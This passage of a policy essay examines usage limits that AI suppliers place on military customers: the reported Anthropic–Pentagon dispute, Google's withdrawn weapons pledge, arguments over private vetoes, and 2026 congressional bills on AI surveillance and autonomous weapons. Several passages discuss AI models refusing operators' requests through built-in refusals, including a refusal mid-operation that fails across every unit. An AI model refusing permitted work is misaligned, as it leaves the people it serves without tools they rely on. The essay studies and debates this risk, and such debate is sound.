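No customer in these cases is known to have given up the use because a supplier refused. But the sample is small and probably biased, because refusals become news when a determined customer fights or finds a replacement. An official who reads a supplier's policy and drops an idea leaves no public record. A refusal also hurts a customer more when the supplier's product is clearly better than its rivals, or when all the suppliers refuse together. The large companies nearly all refused on facial recognition, but smaller ones supplied the technology instead.

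Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. An agency that built its own system would not be bound by any supplier's usage policy.

### How long a company's own rule lasts

Soon after leaving Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It removed that pledge less than seven years later, on February 4, 2025, and promised instead to use human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

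Google made that change openly, and there are reasonable arguments for it. But Google needed nobody's consent, and the people the pledge was meant to protect had no say. In April 2026 the company reportedly licensed its models to the Pentagon for any lawful government purpose, which would have been hard to reconcile with the old text.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has so far lasted longer than Google's pledge. Its rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012 and survived the 2023 revision, although President Trump has since ordered another rewrite. A company's self-imposed rule is not necessarily more durable than a government department's.

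A promise to a customer may last longer than a public pledge because the customer can insist on it, but the promise reportedly made to Israel works against enforcement. According to the commentary *Google and Amazon*, Google's own assessments warned of the risks of Nimbus before it signed the contract. The commentary accuses both companies of ignoring them since. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google could restore its 2018 pledge and still have no right to suspend the Israeli government for breaking it.

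## Are private limits redundant, illegitimate or necessary?

Google reportedly gave up the right to enforce its own rules against Israel, but people disagree about whether a supplier should have that right. Some think private limits only repeat the law. Others think no company should impose them on an elected government, and still others think the law is too weak without them. People on several sides would accept Congress writing the limits instead.

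### If the limits only repeat the law

In February, the Pentagon argued publicly that the restrictions were pointless. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said in a statement carried by Newswav that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, thinks existing policy covers weapons well enough. On this view, an extra clause can only cause trouble, because a supplier and a government lawyer will eventually interpret it differently.

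Some supporters of new limits describe them in much the same way. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed a bill that would ban domestic mass surveillance by the Pentagon's AI. Senator Slotkin's office (2026) says in its summary of the bill that the ban "reinforces these existing protections" in the Constitution and FISA.

Pentagon officials must have expected the clause to have some effect, because rather than accept it, the department tried to cut off a supplier whose model its secretary had praised. One explanation is that the clause went further than the law, as Emil Michael alleged in his memo. Wittes reached the same conclusion, reasoning that the Pentagon was already asking only for lawful uses, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would have been redundant, and Anthropic must have wanted to stop some lawful surveillance.

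But the Pentagon had reasons to refuse even an exact copy of the law. Courts tend to assume that every clause in a contract has some effect, so a judge might decide that a ban on "unlawful surveillance" covered more than the general duty to obey the law. A duplicate clause also lets the company act on its own reading of the law. If a developer's contract in 2013 had barred only surveillance that Section 215 did not authorise, the developer could have read "relevant" narrowly, as the Second Circuit later did, and declared a breach while the surveillance court was still approving the phone-records programme.

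OpenAI's contract fits this explanation. The Pentagon agreed to list the Fourth Amendment, FISA and its own directives in the contract, but the wording mostly leaves the department to decide what they require. It seems to have objected much less to including the law in the contract than to letting a supplier interpret it.

The redundancy argument is stronger for weapons, for now. Wittes suspected in March that the weapons half of the dispute was hypothetical, because the military did not use fully autonomous weapons and Amodei had offered to help with research on making them reliable. Anthropic's restriction may therefore have blocked nothing the Pentagon was about to do. But the Pentagon is now setting up a command for autonomous warfare, and a supplier can negotiate limits more easily before a weapon depends on its model.

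### If no company should decide

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued against private limits the day after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that those who set the terms of war should answer to the American people, who did not elect Amodei. The institute also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

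Soldiers have a more practical worry, that a model's refusal in the middle of a fight could cost lives because officers plan around the tools they train with. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, explain how this could happen even if the supplier acts in good faith. A supplier can build refusals into a model, change its behaviour in an update, or suspend access. Users may not be able to find out why the model refused, and over time they may stop asking for things the supplier dislikes.

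Anthropic could only build refusals into Claude, because it could not reach the copy on the Pentagon's systems. Wei and Shu also propose a remedy that lets suppliers keep their terms. The government would own the software around the models, including the parts that choose a model for each task, keep logs and record a person's approval. Officers could then replace one supplier's model with another's. The test is whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Wei and Shu have not tried their design, but the Pentagon is in a good position to do so because it has agreements with eight companies.

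Abiri also thinks companies lack the authority to set these limits, though he admires Anthropic's refusal. In his view, the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Publishing its principles does not make Anthropic accountable to the people they affect. Abiri cites a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model, and only about half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment was not about war, so it is weak evidence of public opinion on military limits. Unlike Thayer, Abiri wants legislatures, treaties and the public to set the limits, not the Pentagon alone.

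Thayer concedes that a company may decline a sale, and the main reply to him starts from that concession. Wittes argues that a government that dislikes a company's terms can use another product, but may not try to destroy the company. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. Conditions on a sale are also not unusual. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to prefer commercial products, which they often buy on terms close to those other customers accept.

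Four technology trade associations argued to the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. They warned that companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Many of the associations' members sell to the government and use Claude in what they sell, so the associations had their own reasons to want Anthropic to win.

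The accountability argument also supports less than Thayer claims. Voters can hold officials responsible only for what they know about, and the disputed uses are mostly secret. Congress never voted to let agencies buy Americans' data in bulk, and agencies started doing so because they thought no law stopped them. Democratic authority is therefore a strong reason to follow a rule Congress has passed, but a weaker reason to defer to the Pentagon's own lawyers. Thayer could answer that voters can at least replace the president who appoints those lawyers, while they have no power over a company's leaders. Someone who cares more about who decides than about what they decide may find that convincing.

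The timing of a company's refusal also matters a great deal. According to Walter Isaacson, Elon Musk's biographer, Ukrainian forces sent drones to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022 and asked Musk to turn on his Starlink satellite service there. He refused. The Ukrainians had thought coverage already reached that far, so they discovered the limit during the operation. If they had known in advance, they could have planned a different attack.

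A commander can plan around a flat ban in a signed contract. With the exceptions by phone that Michael described, the company would have been making its decision during the operation. Exceptions written in advance, for missile defence for example, would avoid this problem.

Another solution is for the government to keep control of the most important systems. Tech Policy Press describes a provision in a defence bill apparently aimed at companies that wanted to own parts of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and license them to the Pentagon. The provision classifies the work as something only federal employees or the armed forces can do.

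### If the law is not enough

Amodei defends the surveillance restriction mainly by arguing that AI has developed faster than the law. Allison-Hope and Levine, consultants who have spent years on companies' human rights responsibilities, make a broader case in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (2026). They argue that national law can permit violations of human rights, and give Section 702 and the lack of a federal privacy law as American examples. They add that a government may not intend to obey its own laws, citing statements by Trump and Hegseth and the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-protection staff. They concede that the any-lawful-use standard sounds reasonable, since governments are supposed to serve the public and companies their shareholders.

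Their last objection is that a company that accepts an "any lawful use" clause from the US government will find it harder to refuse the same clause in countries whose laws permit far worse. The company could offer the clause only to democracies, but it would then have to judge which governments deserve it, and Thayer wants to keep that kind of decision away from companies.

Allison-Hope and Levine would hold companies to international human rights law instead. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to honour human rights as far as they can when national law conflicts with those rights. Governments wrote the human rights treaties, so this standard is less arbitrary than one company's ethics. But terms such as "arbitrary" interference with privacy are as open to dispute as "mass surveillance", and a company would still have to choose an interpretation.

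Secrecy is a more direct reason for private limits. Few people whose messages an agency searches ever get to court, but a supplier with a contract, if it found out about the searches, could object without proving a personal injury.

### The soldier who might refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out large operations, and any of them might refuse. American troops must obey lawful orders, but an unlawful order does not excuse a soldier who knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them out. Most of the soldiers there did not refuse, so this check is unreliable. But people who refuse can also report what they saw, as Thompson did the same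 day.

Amodei alluded to this check when he wrote that autonomous weapons lack the "critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". In a passage that Abiri quotes, Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies the idea to the model. It compares Claude's duty not to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters.

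The loss may be greater in surveillance than in combat, because reading people's messages used to take so many staff. In the earlier example, an agency needed 250 analysts for a year to read a million people's posts. If the project is illegal and each analyst has a 1 percent chance of refusing and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If five people run a model instead, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The 92 percent figure is probably too high, because colleagues influence each other and managers pick people they trust, but the project is still much less likely to be exposed when five people know about it than when 250 do.

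Anthropic's weapons restriction protects this check better than its surveillance restriction does. The weapons restriction requires a human decision, so it keeps at least one person who could refuse. The surveillance restriction is a contract term that forbids a use, but it does not bring back the 245 missing analysts, who could have objected when someone gave the order.

A developer could build refusals into a model, but they would differ from a soldier's. A soldier who wrongly refuses may face a court-martial, and the army loses one soldier, whereas a model that wrongly refuses could fail on the same day in every unit that uses it. The D.C. Circuit majority treated built-in refusals as a security risk for a similar reason. The passage about the soldier may not apply to the models that soldiers use, since those models may be trained differently.

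The human check is also politically contested. In November 2025 Slotkin and five other Democrats in Congress released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. President Trump called the video seditious.

### Whether a usage policy can fill the gap

Even if the law has gaps, a usage policy may be a poor substitute. Its terms are often vague. Wittes cites the UN's disarmament office, which acknowledges that lethal autonomous weapons have no agreed definition. He asks whether Anthropic would really object to Claude running a more autonomous defence against drones and missiles, even though falling debris from such defences regularly kills people. A contract with the military also does not bind other agencies. Immigration officers could still use a model to find migrants, and Wittes thinks Anthropic can prevent this only by not selling to them.

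Private limits are also easy to break on a closed network. The company can easily change them, as Google did with its weapons pledge, and the customer can easily avoid them by choosing another supplier. These are reasons to expect little from usage restrictions, but not to forbid them, because a weak check does not usually weaken the others. It could if legislators decided that the companies had dealt with the problem. Abiri calls Anthropic's constitution a placeholder for public institutions that do not yet exist, and has a similar fear that people will mistake it for those institutions.

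### Writing the limits into law

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, even a well-intentioned one, should write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but he blamed the lack of clear rules for the distrust behind the dispute. Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" to guide them and that Congress was at fault.

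On March 17 she introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which contains precise versions of both limits. The Pentagon could not use AI:

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", whatever the origin of the data
- to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

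The surveillance clause would stop the Army analyst who wants a list of sympathisers from a million purchased posts, even though the Army bought the data lawfully, because he has no legal basis specific to each writer. The clause is stricter than OpenAI's contract because it applies whether or not the surveillance is intentional. It would bind the NSA and the DIA, which are part of the Pentagon, but not the FBI, the CIA or ICE. It protects foreigners in the United States but not Americans abroad. It has no exception for guarding bases, so it might rule out the lawful face-matching cameras at the Pentagon's doors that Wittes gives as an example.

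The weapons clause adds supervision to the directive's requirement of human judgment. It also requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023, so the Pentagon could not loosen those rules by rewriting the directive. OpenAI may have failed to get the same protection by contract.

The defence secretary could personally waive the weapons limit for one system, for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely to go wrong than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. The commander's drone swarm would probably need a waiver, because she cannot supervise it after launch. Pentagon lawyers might argue, though, that the "appropriate" level of supervision can be very low. To get a waiver, the military would first have to measure how often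 its own crews attack the wrong vehicle. Congress would hear of each waiver within five days, instead of the present 30. The surveillance limit has no waiver.

The bill sets no penalties and gives no one a right to sue, so inspectors general and congressional committees would have to enforce it. If it passed, both limits would become part of "any lawful use" for every supplier, including makers of the small recognition programs that Anthropic's terms do not cover. Government lawyers could still stretch "articulable legal basis" in a classified memo, as they stretched "relevant". A supplier with the same words in its contract could object to that interpretation if it found out.

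Other Democrats introduced their own bills in June. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a named commander to have final discretion over force, and would require records of how each weapon selected its targets, according to his office's summary (2026). Its surveillance ban is narrower than Slotkin's because it applies only when the Pentagon profiles or monitors people "based solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, so an official could avoid it by giving a second reason. But the bill would also cover the Pentagon's support for other agencies and protect staff who report misuse.

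Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting" in its definition of high-consequence AI, which would cover systems like Maven. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require senior Pentagon approval for some high-consequence uses. Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic who thinks it is "misleading" to suggest that the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI.

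### The defence bill and the next Congress

Few bills like these pass on their own. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed no co-sponsors for Slotkin's bill and no action after the bill's introduction. As early as March, Schiff was considering attaching his proposal to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

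The Senate Armed Services Committee put limits on military AI into its draft in June. Liang explains that the committee took most of the wording from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added parts of one by Mark Kelly. The draft would write the directive's reviews into statute, require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", create a record of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Republicans accepted the wording in the committee's starting text. Slotkin took that as a sign of agreement between the parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

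The draft is weaker on surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But Liang finds the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

| Bill | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Progress |
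|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No AI monitoring of people in the US without an individual legal basis | Human judgment and supervision, with a one-year waiver | Introduced in March |
| Gillibrand | No domestic surveillance of Americans | No use of most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced in June |
| Schiff | No profiling based solely on the exercise of rights; limits on buying data | A named commander, reviews and targeting records | Introduced in June |
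| Senate defence bill | A ban, but less specific than in the separate bills | The directive's reviews in statute, with human supervision and a way to stop an attack | The committee approved it; the Senate has not |
| House defence bill | No ban reported | An order to the Pentagon to update its own directive | The House passed it in July |

Disputes unrelated to AI have held up the defence bill. On July 14 a motion to start debate in the Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats blocked it because of the Iran war, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The block also delayed the AI limits that Democratic senators had written. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under rules that attached a stricter voter identification bill. Senate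 Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass the voter identification bill, and President Trump said he would sign nothing else until it reached him.

Defence authorisations have become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. Congress had still not passed this one on November 17, when a former Republican congressman was urging it to drop provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Congress could still pass a compromise in December, and the same bill might also renew Section 702. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse.

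Democrats won both houses in November, so the party that wrote all these AI bills will control the committees from January. The news site Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The limits on weapons probably have a better chance of passing than a precise ban on surveillance. They mostly put the Pentagon's own directive into law, Republicans on the Senate committee have already accepted them, and the same draft encourages the military to use more autonomous weapons. The surveillance ban would stop intelligence agencies from doing something they do now, and both parties have members who defend those agencies.

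Either limit would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats would also need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence authorisation in January 2021, but that bill had large majorities in both parties. This year's House version passed by four votes.
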